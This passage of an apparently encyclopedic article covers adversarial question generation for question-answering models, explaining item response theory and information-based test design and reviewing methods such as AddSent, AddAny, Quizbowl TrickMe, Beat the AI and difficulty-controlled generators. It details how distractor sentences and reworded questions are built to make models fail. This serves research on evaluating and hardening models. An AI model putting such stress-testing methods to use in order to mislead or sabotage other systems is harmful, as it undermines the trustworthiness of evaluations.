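# Automatic adversarial question generation for question-answering models, and how difficulty control shapes the test

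## What a question-answering test measures and what makes a question hard

Automatic adversarial question generation is the use of a program to write questions that a particular question-answering model will probably get wrong, or will get right at a rate the tester has chosen. The question writer is the program that produces the questions, and it can be anything from a few hand-made rules to a large language model. The answering model is the system being tested. Generating test questions by program began in the testing of people, where it is called automatic item generation. John Bormuth first described it in the 1960s. A specialist usually drafts a template, and a program turns it into a family of questions. The adversarial version targets the weaknesses of one test-taker.

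### Formats and scores

Most question-answering tests take one of three forms. In extraction, the model copies the answer from a given passage. In multiple choice, it picks from a short list containing the correct answer and some wrong ones, called distractors. In free answering, it writes its own answer, with or without a passage to consult. Every form needs an answer key, which lists the answers that the test's makers recorded as correct.

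Suppose a passage reads "The bridge opened in May 1932, after nine years of work", and the question asks when the bridge opened. The key, or correct answer, is "May 1932". The question is easy to mark if it is multiple-choice. The model's score on the whole test is its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. With four candidate answers per question, a model that picks at random scores about 25 percent.

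Extracted answers are harder to score. Exact match gives one point only if the model's words agree with the key, usually after the marking program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. If the key is "May 1932", the answer "in May 1932" gets zero. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It takes the share of the model's words that appear in the key (precision, here 2/3) and the share of the key's words that the model produced (recall, here 2/2), and combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.8. But F1 can score a wrong answer above a fair one. "May 1923" earns 0.5 because it shares one of its two words with the key, while "It opened in the spring of 1932" earns only 0.25. For free answers, testers therefore often ask a person or a second model to judge the meaning, though the judge's mistakes then affect the score too.

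The solve rate is the share of attempts at a question, or of questions in a set, that the answering model gets right. The solve rate for a set can differ greatly from the solve rates for individual questions in it.

### Why people write adversarial questions

Over time, ordinary test sets lose their ability to separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. It counted a benchmark as saturated when its top models' scores were too close together to separate statistically and were also near the highest score any model had reached. Nearly half were saturated, older ones more often. The exact proportion depends on how error is estimated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the study's error estimate uses the square root of the number of questions, so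 a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. With the actual number instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation category. The study also found that keeping test questions private did little to delay saturation, but this evidence is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private.

The other complaint is that a model can score well for the wrong reason. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A negative word such as "not" in the second sentence is a strong hint that the right label is "contradiction", so a model that has learned this hint can score points without using the meaning of either sentence. Adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because they contain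 the same hint.

An adversarial question is one that someone wrote or selected because they expected a particular model to answer it wrongly. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that the question be much easier for a person than for a model. This stricter definition rules out questions that are just obscure, but it requires the tester to collect human answers, which is expensive.

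Questions that are adversarial for one generation of models may not be for the next. Sung and colleagues compared human answers with those of ten models released between 2020 and 2024, on four sets of questions built to be adversarial. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four in 2020 but lost most of its adversarial effect over the next four years. By 2022, models did better than people on two other sets, FM2 and Bamboogle, with a lead of 12 percentage points on Bamboogle. The people who answered Bamboogle were crowdworkers, and experts might have stayed ahead of the models for longer, but the trend in the models' favour is hard to dispute.

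### Three meanings of "hard"

Researchers use the word difficulty for several quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The easiest kind of difficulty to measure is how often one model fails a question. For example, if the model answers correctly in two of eight attempts, its solve rate is 25 percent. A program can run this test thousands of times a day unsupervised. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points in this example, and it describes only that model.

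Difficulty can also be measured by how often test-takers fail a question, which is what a schoolteacher means by a hard question. Measuring it this way requires a varied group of models or people. If one model mixes up digits and answers "May 1923" about the bridge while forty others get it right, the question is hard for that model but easy for the population.

Structural difficulty is the number of facts the test-taker must combine, or the number of calculation steps between the passage and the answer. Anyone can count these from the question, without testing a model, but the count predicts failure imperfectly. A typical Bamboogle question asks for the capital of the second-largest US state by area, which takes two steps, first to Texas and then to Austin. Sung and colleagues think this simple two-step pattern is probably why the set stopped being adversarial. One of their examples, "Who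 founded Tbilisi?", takes only one step, but most people can't answer it because they never knew the fact.

All of this assumes that the question is valid, meaning that it is clear and answerable and has a correct answer key. Sung and colleagues give an example of an invalid question, which asks for the capital of Georgia. Atlanta and Tbilisi are both right, depending on which Georgia the writer meant. Test-takers may fail this question as often as the one about Tbilisi's founder, so a program that only counts failures cannot tell the two apart. A question writer looking for failures will collect both valid and ambiguous questions, along with questions whose answer key is wrong.

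### Item response theory

Psychologists who build exams for people met this problem long ago. Their standard tool is item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale ("item" is the trade's word for a question). In the two-parameter version, the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

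When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5. So a question's difficulty, in this theory, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. P approaches 1 as ability rises above that point and 0 as ability falls below it. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how steeply P rises with ability, and so how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

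Suppose two questions have the same difficulty, 0, but one has discrimination a = 2 and the other a = 0.5. A weak test-taker with ability −1 has a 12 percent chance of answering the first correctly and a 38 percent chance on the second. For a strong test-taker with ability +1, the chances are 88 and 62 percent. The first question is therefore harder than the second for the weak test-taker but easier for the strong one. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, remarks that this reversal upsets some psychometricians. It also means that ranking questions by hardness requires specifying the test-taker's ability.

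To find the numbers, testers give the questions to many test-takers and look for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The "many" is essential. Rearranging the formula gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(ability − difficulty)

and one model's solve rate fixes only the left-hand side. A solve rate of 25 percent makes it about −1.1. That fits a sharp question (a = 1) lying 1.1 units above the model's ability, and it fits equally well a nearly useless one (a = 0.1) lying 11 units above. A question writer that watches a single answering model can steer P. It has no way to see a.

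For the ambiguous question about Georgia, whether a test-taker picks the city in the answer key is mostly luck, so ability hardly matters and a is near zero. If strong and weak test-takers both get a faulty question right 10 percent of the time, the best-fitting curve has a tiny a and an enormous difficulty, so the faulty question can be rated the hardest on the test.

### How much one question reveals

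Some questions are more useful than others for estimating a test-taker's ability. The theory measures this usefulness with Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown, here the ability. For a right-or-wrong outcome, it is the square of the rate at which P changes with ability (the signal) divided by the variance of the outcome (the noise).

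Differentiating the formula for P gives a slope of aP(1 − P). The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is P(1 − P). So

information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The derivative of the information with respect to P is a²(1 − 2P), which is zero at P = 0.5, where the information peaks at a²/4. The tester learns almost nothing from a question the model is nearly certain to get right or nearly certain to get wrong.

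If the answers to different questions are independent given ability, the information from each question adds up, and the variance of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total. With a = 1, a hundred questions at P = 0.5 give 25 units of information, for a standard error of 0.2. A hundred questions at P = 0.1 give 9 units, so the tester would need about 278 of them (100 × 0.25/0.09) to reach the same precision.

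| Chance of a correct answer (P) | Information per question | Questions needed, relative to P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25a² | 1 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.24a² | 1.04 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21a² | 1.2 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09a² | 2.8 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.02a² | 13 |

The curve is so flat near its peak that a question keeps at least 96 percent of its maximum information when the chance of a correct answer is anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. This argument therefore gives no reason to hold a model's accuracy within a band as narrow as 50 to 52 percent. Discrimination, a, often matters more, because information is proportional to its square. A question with a = 1 supplies 0.09 units of information even at P = 0.1, more than the 0.0625 units that a question with a = 0.5 supplies at its best, P = 0.5.

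The formula applies to each question separately, not to a model's overall accuracy. A model can score 50 percent on a set because every question is a toss-up for it, or because it is nearly certain to pass half the questions and fail the other half. If its chances of answering correctly in the second case are 0.98 and 0.02, the tester needs about thirteen times as many questions as in the first.

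Independence can also fail, as it easily might with generated questions. If a question writer finds one trick that works and writes fifty variations on it, the sum counts fifty questions' worth of information, even though all the answers depend on whether the model falls for that one trick.

### Lucky guesses

Multiple choice shifts the best point upwards. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that a test-taker of very low ability still gets the question right:

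P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Guessing adds noise, which reduces the information a question gives, especially where P is low and a correct answer is quite likely to be luck. *The Three-Parameter Model* (de Ayala, 2022) gives a formula for where information peaks once guessing is possible. Expressed as a solve rate, the peak is at (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4. With four equally tempting candidates, c is 0.25 and the most informative solve rate is about 68 percent. The question supplies 0.155a² there and 0.11a² at a solve rate of 50 percent, compared with a maximum of 0.25a² for a question nobody can guess. For true-or-false questions, the most informative solve rate is about 81 percent.

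In practice, the guessing floor is usually lower than one over the number of candidates, as de Ayala notes, because some wrong candidates attract people who do not know the answer. With a floor of 0.15, a question is most informative when the chance of a correct answer is about 62 percent. More attractive wrong candidates lower the floor and move this ideal closer to 50 percent.

### Choosing questions by information

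Exam boards use the formula to run adaptive tests, in which a computer re-estimates the test-taker's ability after each answer and picks the unused question with the most information. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did the same with language models. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested six other models at many points during training. To check the estimates, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same skill. With ten random questions scored by plain accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring ten random questions with item response theory reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the ten adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection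 helps mainly when the test is short.

The adaptive test also almost entirely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, since these tend to have low discrimination. The answers of 102 other models showed which questions had low discrimination, but no such answers exist for a newly generated question.

An adaptive test picks informative questions instead of representative ones, so, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, the pass rate on them need not match the pass rate on the full benchmark. A weak model given easy questions and a strong model given hard ones can both score near 50 percent. The difference between them shows in the difficulty of the questions, and the percentage by itself is close to meaningless. The same is true of any test whose maker has fixed the solve rate in advance.

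The two-parameter model places every test-taker on a single scale from weak to strong, but a question-answering model may be good at arithmetic and poor at history. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shows that when several abilities are involved, the question with the most information is not necessarily the one that most reduces the uncertainty. The fitted scale also cannot rank the hardest questions. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the questions none of their 102 models solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A successful adversarial question writer produces many questions of this kind.

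## Attacks on reading-comprehension models, by program and by people, 2017–2021

The first automatic attacks on question-answering models changed the passages rather than the questions. In 2017 the usual test of reading comprehension was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), an extraction test with 107,785 questions that people had written about Wikipedia paragraphs. The best system scored 84.7 F1 and people scored 91.2, which made the task look nearly solved. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) wrote programs to test their suspicion that the systems were mostly matching words.

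### AddSent and AddAny

Their main program, AddSent, puts one extra sentence at the end of the passage. The sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

1. The program alters the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for their antonyms, and names and numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If it finds nothing to change, it gives up and leaves the passage as it was.
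2. It picks a fake answer. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer by hand for each. For this question the fake is "Central Park".
3. About fifty hand-written grammar rules join the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer.
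5. The program appends each surviving version to the passage, runs the answering model on it, and keeps the version that draws the worst answer.

The original answer key still holds, because the new sentence is about a different company.

AddAny drops the requirement of grammar. It starts with ten random common words and visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries twenty random common words and every word of the question, and it keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. Expected F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. AddAny uses this average because the F1 of the model's top answer stays the same until that answer changes, so it can't be used to compare words that leave the answer unchanged. The search can take thousands of queries per question, and it produces gibberish full of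 words from the question.

Jia and Liang tested AddSent on sixteen published models, using 1,000 SQuAD questions. They had not used twelve of these models while developing the attack. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. AddAny, which they ran on four models, cut average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7.

AddSent's figure somewhat overstates the models' weakness, because the program keeps the worst of up to five attempts. People's scores also fell under that rule, from 92.6 to 79.5, mainly because someone among several groups of readers will make a mistake. A fairer comparison adds one approved sentence, chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, only 3.4 points below their normal score, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6.

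When an added sentence made one of the four main models fail, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6 percent of the time. The strongest version of BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, tended to answer correctly despite the attack when the question shared a run of words with the original passage. A four-word run appeared in 41.5 percent of its successes and 21.0 percent of its failures. Jia and Liang used the term overstability for the models' tendency to keep treating a sentence as relevant after a changed word had made it irrelevant. Image classifiers were known for the opposite fault, changing their answers when someone added invisible noise to a picture.

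AddSent's passages transferred well, meaning that those altered to fool one model also did much damage to another. Passages chosen against Match-LSTM, another neural reader, lowered BiDAF's score to 40.3, not far from the 34.3 it scored on passages chosen against BiDAF itself. AddAny's strings of words transferred much less. The strings that cut the strongest version of BiDAF to 2.7 left both versions of Match-LSTM at around 50. AddAny had far more freedom to fit its strings to the target model, and much of what it found was specific to that model.

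Retraining did not fix the weakness. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages that contained AddSent's raw sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a short list of stock fake answers.

Google's language model BERT, released in 2018, raised scores on these passages without clearly removing the flaw. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), a version of BERT trained with small disturbances to its internal representation of the words had the best AddSent results. The paper attributes this largely to higher accuracy on ordinary questions, since the improvement relative to that accuracy was mediocre.

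### Rewording the question

An attacker can also leave the passage alone and reword the question. Jia and Liang avoided this because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and a question whose meaning has changed needs a new answer key. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for edits that preserve the meaning but change the model's answer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises their procedure. For each question the model answers correctly, a program generates paraphrases until the answer changes or a similarity score drops too low. It then compares each successful paraphrase with its original and extracts a general rule, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun. It discards rules that alter the meaning and picks a small set from the rest that changes many answers with little repetition.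 Finally, a person reviews the set and marks the rules that expose real bugs.

The rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs human experts found. Ribeiro and colleagues greatly reduced the bugs by retraining on reworded examples, with no loss of accuracy.

But a rule that turns "what" into "which" can only test whether a model is sensitive to those two words. The reworded question asks for the same fact and takes the same number of steps to answer, so the rule cannot reveal, for example, that a model is unable to add two numbers. More ambitious rewording tends to make the question invalid. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tried using a neural network to change the sentence structure of paragraph-long quiz questions, but only 3 percent of its paraphrases were valid, so they gave the task to people instead.

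### Quiz writers who could see the model's guesses

The writers came from Quizbowl, an academic quiz in which a moderator reads a paragraph of clues aloud, hardest first, and a player may interrupt at any point to answer. As a writer typed a question, the screen showed the answering model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced them. The writers tried to make the model answer wrongly, or at least later.

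In one example, a writer starts a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed the composer a theme. The system answers Brahms almost immediately, and the writer notices that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaces the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the system guesses Chopin. Later the system recognises the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", but the writer can translate it into German, and a good player can still work out the answer.

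In this way 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, the set introduced earlier as TrickMe. They wrote 807 of them against a retrieval system, which searches old questions and Wikipedia for matching words, and 406 against a neural network. The questions were not unfairly hard for people. In a trial of sixty adversarial questions and sixty ordinary championship questions, players answered 89.7 percent of the adversarial ones correctly and 84.2 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed in earlier on the adversarial ones.

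Questions written to defeat the retrieval system also worked against a second neural network that no writer had targeted. Its accuracy fell from 54.1 percent on ordinary questions to 32.4 percent on these. Questions written against the targeted neural network, however, barely affected the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this is because writers had to remove familiar names to beat the retrieval system, which matches words, and the neural networks relied on those names too. Writers could mislead the network they targeted with a slighter change, such as adding an unfamiliar clue. In one question about Tiananmen Square, a joke about "the history of shaving" stopped the network from recognising a clue it had recognised before. Such additions have little effect on a retrieval system because it largely ignores words that match nothing.

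The attack also worked on a stronger model, the best Quizbowl system of the time, which came from the company Studio Ousia and combined neural networks, retrieval and a database of facts. In 2017 it had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. On forty questions written to fool the plain retrieval system, a comparable human team beat the Studio Ousia system 300–30.

In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of difficulty was a reworded clue (38 percent). Another 25 percent required several steps of reasoning, which no rewording rule would have added. In 26 percent, the clues were absent from the models' training data, so part of the gap between people and machines came from what the models had been trained on.

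### Beat the AI

Wallace and colleagues let writers submit a question even if the model answered it correctly, but Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, accepted only questions the model got wrong. They repeated the whole collection against three models of increasing strength. BiDAF was the weakest. BERT was much stronger because its makers had first trained it on a huge amount of general text, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, was stronger still. All three had been trained on SQuAD to extract answers from a passage.

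A crowdworker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model also answered the question, and if its answer overlapped with the worker's by more than 40 percent F1, the model won and the worker had to try again. The low threshold kept workers from winning over small differences in wording, such as "New York City" instead of "New York". Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4 percent of their questions, BERT with 47.1 percent and RoBERTa with 44.0 percent. The collection for each model ended with 12,000 questions.

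Each set contains only questions that the model under attack got wrong, so that model's exact-match score on its own set is zero. To test how much of this was due to chance, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with a different random starting point and order of examples. The new copies got 11.6 percent (BiDAF), 18.9 percent (BERT) and 16.1 percent (RoBERTa) of their sets exactly right, so the original models' failures on those questions were specific to one training run. Bartolo and colleagues suggested attacking several copies at once.

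The table gives average F1 for new copies of each model, trained only on SQuAD. The bottom row gives the scores of ordinary crowdworkers.

| Who answers | SQuAD | Questions written against BiDAF | Questions written against BERT | Questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
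| Crowdworkers | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

On the questions written against BiDAF, the stronger models BERT and RoBERTa scored more than 20 points lower than on SQuAD, but about three times as high as BiDAF. RoBERTa lost half its score on the questions written against BERT. Questions written against stronger models were harder for every model and slightly harder for people. RoBERTa beat BERT on the first two adversarial sets but trailed it on the one written against RoBERTa, which raises a question of fairness discussed in a later section.

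People trying to fool a model also wrote questions in a different style from SQuAD's. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 percent of SQuAD questions but only 8 percent of those written to fool BiDAF. Questions written to fool stronger models more often required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

Questions written against stronger models may also have been faulty more often. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three extra crowdworkers gave the recorded answer. About 88 percent of the questions written against BiDAF passed, compared with 85 percent for BERT and 83 percent for RoBERTa. The check cannot distinguish a faulty question from a valid one that was too hard for all three crowdworkers, so they probably removed some valid questions when they dropped the failures from the validation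 and test sets.

The questions written against BiDAF stayed useful longer for training than for testing. RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 on the questions written against it when trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF instead raised that score to 39.9, close to the 41.0 it reached with questions written against RoBERTa itself. Training only on the questions written against RoBERTa lowered its SQuAD score from 82.8 to 72.1, but adding the full SQuAD training set removed the loss. The BiDAF set was already becoming outdated as a test in the paper that introduced it, where RoBERTa, trained on all the data together, scored 74.1 on it, close to the crowdworkers' 78.5.

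### A generator trained on adversarial questions

The three collections, together called AdversarialQA, cost about $27,000. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Max Bartolo and others used them to train a program that could write similar questions for free. The program has four stages, and a fifth step retrains the answering model on the questions it produces.

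Most of the work used SQuAD's own passages. One version added other Wikipedia passages, excluding the 0.3 percent that overlapped with the test sets.

**Proposing answers.** A model reads the passage and marks stretches of text that someone might ask about. For a stretch that runs from word i to word j, it calculates

p = σ(sᵢ · eⱼ / √d)

Here sᵢ is a list of d numbers that represents word i as a possible start, and eⱼ represents word j as a possible end. The product is large when the two fit together, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts it to a probability. Because every pair of start and end gets its own probability, overlapping answers such as "2016" and "February 7, 2016" can both be selected. The method found 44 percent of the answers that people had chosen for the same passages, compared with 30 percent for listing the named entities.

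BART, a language model that turns one text into another, receives the passage and an answer and writes a question that fits the answer. It learned to do this from AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions. The training data affects the style of the questions. Given a passage about Doctor Who and the answer "Derek Jacobi", a version trained only on SQuAD asked "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" A version trained only on AdversarialQA asked "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?"

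The adversarial style also led to more mistakes. The researchers checked 30 questions from each version by hand and found that 23 from the AdversarialQA version were valid, compared with 28 from the version trained on both sources. The most common mistake was a well-formed question that did not fit its answer, which happened most often when BART generated complicated questions.

Six copies of RoBERTa, trained from different random starting points, filter and relabel the generated questions by trying to answer each one. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one as a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct because a model produced it. If no two agree, the program discards the question. For example, if the intended answer is "John Simm" but BART has written a question whose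 correct answer is "Derek Jacobi", and four of the six copies answer "Derek Jacobi", the program keeps the question and corrects its answer.

Using answering models to filter adversarial questions risks discarding the questions that would defeat those models. A strict filter, which kept a question only if all six copies gave the intended answer, left about 250,000 questions. A RoBERTa trained only on those scored 40.3 F1 on the questions written against RoBERTa. Relabelling kept about 529,000 questions and raised the score to 44.6. Part of the gain came from quality, because relabelling still led by two points when the researchers used 15,000 questions from each method. Also dropping the less confident answer proposals brought the score to 45.9, compared with 32.8 for unfiltered questions. But agreement between only two of the six copies is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because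 the copies share an architecture and training data and can easily make the same mistake.

RoBERTa was trained first on 314,811 generated questions and then on the human-written ones from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Its score on the questions written to fool it rose from 53.1 to 58.0.

The most convincing test had new people try to fool the models. The researchers randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of four models, without revealing which, and paid 20 cents per question plus 50 cents for each validated question that the model got wrong. An expert checked every question that seemed to have fooled the model. The researchers calculated the model's error rate on each crowdworker's questions and averaged these rates, so that a few prolific people could not dominate the result.

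| Training data for RoBERTa | Crowdworkers | Average rate of fooling the model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus generated questions on SQuAD passages | 32 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million questions on other passages | 30 | 12.3% |

Training on the generated questions halved the rate at which people could fool the model, to 8.8 percent. Adding another 1.5 million generated questions did not lower the rate further. It was 12.3 percent with them, but about thirty people tested each model, so the difference may be due to chance.

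The older attacks also became less effective. The same four models were tested on CheckList, a set of small skill tests in which an irrelevant edit should leave the answer unchanged. Adding a random sentence to the passage changed the answer in 14.5 percent of cases for the model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and in 6.3 percent after it was also trained on generated questions about SQuAD passages. Contractions such as "What's" for "What is", the sort of edit that Ribeiro's rules make, changed 5.0 percent of answers before this extra training and 1.6 percent after.

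BART learned to imitate questions that had fooled earlier models. No one measured during training whether an answering model failed the questions BART wrote, and users could not ask it for harder or easier ones.

### A randomized comparison

*Beat the AI* compared new adversarial questions with SQuAD, which different workers had written years earlier for different pay, and any of those differences might have affected the results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group earned a bonus for fooling BERT, another for fooling ELECTRA (a slightly stronger model of the same family), and the third wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages. The project took seven months,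 cost about $50,000, and produced more than 150,000 questions.

From these, Kaushik and colleagues built training sets of equal size. The BERT group had three sets of about 11,300 questions each. One contained only the questions that had fooled BERT, another contained a random sample of all the questions the group had written, and the third contained ordinary questions about the same passages.

The gains carried over to other adversarial tests. On the *Beat the AI* questions written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model got 21.9 percent exactly right when trained on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8 percent when trained on ordinary questions.

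On twelve outside datasets, covering subjects from news to biomedicine, training on adversarial questions mostly hurt performance. BERT did significantly better after ordinary training on nine of the twelve, and by more than 10 percentage points on six of those. For the biomedical questions, exact match was 35.1 percent after ordinary training and 23.5 percent after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The main exception was DROP, a test heavy in arithmetic and comparison whose questions were also written to beat a model. Adversarial training often helped there.

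Training on the random draw usually worked better than training on the successful questions alone. On the biomedical set the random draw gave 30.3 percent, about halfway between the other two. So any benefit came more from people trying to fool the model than from their succeeding.

The mix of question types may explain why. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample from workers trying to fool BERT and 50 in the set of questions that did fool it. BERT was good at dates, so workers learned to avoid them, and keeping only the questions BERT got wrong removed about half of the date questions that remained. A model trained on the resulting set gets little practice with dates. Faulty questions may also have contributed, since a question with a wrong answer key counts as fooling the model, and validators checked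 only about a fifth of the questions.

The 2021 generator's questions, by contrast, improved scores on nine of the same twelve outside datasets, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kaushik and colleagues held the number of questions fixed and replaced ordinary ones with adversarial ones. Bartolo and colleagues kept all of SQuAD and added more than 300,000 generated questions. None of their four final models trained on an equal number of ordinary generated questions, so the improvement on outside datasets may come more from the number of questions than from their adversarial style. Kaushik and colleagues saw some of the same effect when they added 23,100 existing ordinary questions to every training set, and the models trained on adversarial questions caught up on several of the outside tests.

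### What newer models did to these results

All these scores come from models that are now obsolete. BiDAF, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each needed thousands of worked examples to learn to answer questions, and in these studies they could answer only by selecting text from a given passage. Changing the model could already matter as much as improving the training method. On the questions written against RoBERTa, an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA scored 58.0 F1, while RoBERTa needed the 314,811 generated questions to reach the same score.

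Later general-purpose language models can answer in their own words, without a passage or special training. This fits Sung and colleagues' finding that TrickMe had lost most of its adversarial effect by 2024.

Language models have also made questions easier to produce. AddSent needed fifty grammar rules and eight crowdworkers to produce a usable sentence, and the 2021 generator was trained on 30,000 human-written adversarial questions. A current language model can rewrite a passage or draft a multi-step question from a short instruction, although someone still has to check the answer key.

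## Generators that accept a difficulty setting, 2018–2026

The 2021 generator had no difficulty setting, but other researchers had been building generators with one since 2018. These generators take a passage and a difficulty level as input, so they need training questions labeled by difficulty. Ordinary question sets don't have these labels, so each method first has to create them. How it does this largely determines what kind of question a user gets when asking for a "hard" one.

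### Labels from two answering models

Gao, Bing and colleagues (2018), in *Difficulty Controllable Generation of Reading Comprehension Questions*, built the first neural generator of this kind for ordinary text. They labelled SQuAD questions by difficulty using two answering models, R-Net and BiDAF. A question counted as easy if both models got it exactly right and as hard if both failed, and they discarded questions on which the models disagreed. Since a model does unusually well on questions it saw in training, they split SQuAD into nine parts and labelled each part with models trained on the others. This gave 44,723 easy questions and 31,332 hard ones. Three annotators rated the difficulty of 100 questions from each group from 1 to 3. The easy questions averaged 1.90 and the hard ones 2.52, so the labels agreed at least roughly with human judgement.

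The generator receives a sentence, the intended answer, and a label. One neural network reads the sentence and a second writes the question word by word. The generator uses the label in two places.

The first signal is global: the program looks up a list of ten numbers for "easy" or "hard" and adds it to the summary of the sentence from which the second network starts writing. The other signal works on individual words. Easy questions tend to reuse words close to the answer. For example, "What is the atomic number of the element oxygen?" reuses "atomic number", which is right beside the answer in the sentence "Oxygen is a chemical element with symbol O and atomic number 8". In easy questions, the content words shared with the sentence were on average 7.67 words from the answer, compared with 9.71 in hard questions. The generator therefore gives each word of the sentence a code for its distance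 from the answer, with one set of codes for easy questions and another for hard ones.

Gao and colleagues then ran R-Net and BiDAF on the generated questions. R-Net got 85.8 percent of the easy ones exactly right and 26.7 percent of the hard ones. Most of this gap came from the source material rather than the difficulty setting, since a generator with no difficulty input produced a similar split, 82.2 and 34.2 percent. The "easy" questions were generated from sentences and answers whose original SQuAD question had already been easy.

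The better test keeps the sentence and the answer fixed and reverses the label. When the generator received "hard" instead of "easy", R-Net's exact-match score fell by 12.9 points and BiDAF's by 12.4. When it received "easy" instead of "hard", the scores rose by 12.7 and 11.2 points. The label affected difficulty, but the choice of sentence and answer mattered far more. R-Net still got about 73 percent right on questions generated from easy material with the "hard" label, and only about 39 percent on questions generated from hard material with the "easy" label.

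Most of the effect came from the word-position signal, which produced a 12.4-point gap for R-Net on the easy material even without the global signal. In one example, about the electric guitar in rock music, the easy setting gave "what is often emphasised?", which uses a word right next to the answer in the source sentence. The hard setting gave "what is a solo lead instrument?", which uses words from the far end of the sentence. The second question is also vaguer, since a violin can be a solo lead instrument too.

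That vagueness makes the difficulty measurement less reliable, because a model that gives a sensible reply to an off-target question is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. Annotators judged that 76 percent of the easy questions but only 64 percent of the hard ones were about the intended answer. Gao and colleagues reply that the generator without difficulty control was off target even more often on the hard material (58 percent relevant), yet its questions were easier. This is a fair point, but the annotators did not rate the questions from the reversed labels, so some of the 12-point gap could still come from irrelevance. Gao and colleagues also measured difficulty with the same two types of model that they had used to produce the labels.

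### Counting the steps

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding the Growth*, objected to the definition itself. To call a question hard because a model fails it gives no account of what difficulty is or how one would add more of it, and it allows only two levels. They defined difficulty instead as the number of inference steps a reader needs to get to the answer. A program can then build the question to order. Their method works like this when the answer is "Tom Cruise":

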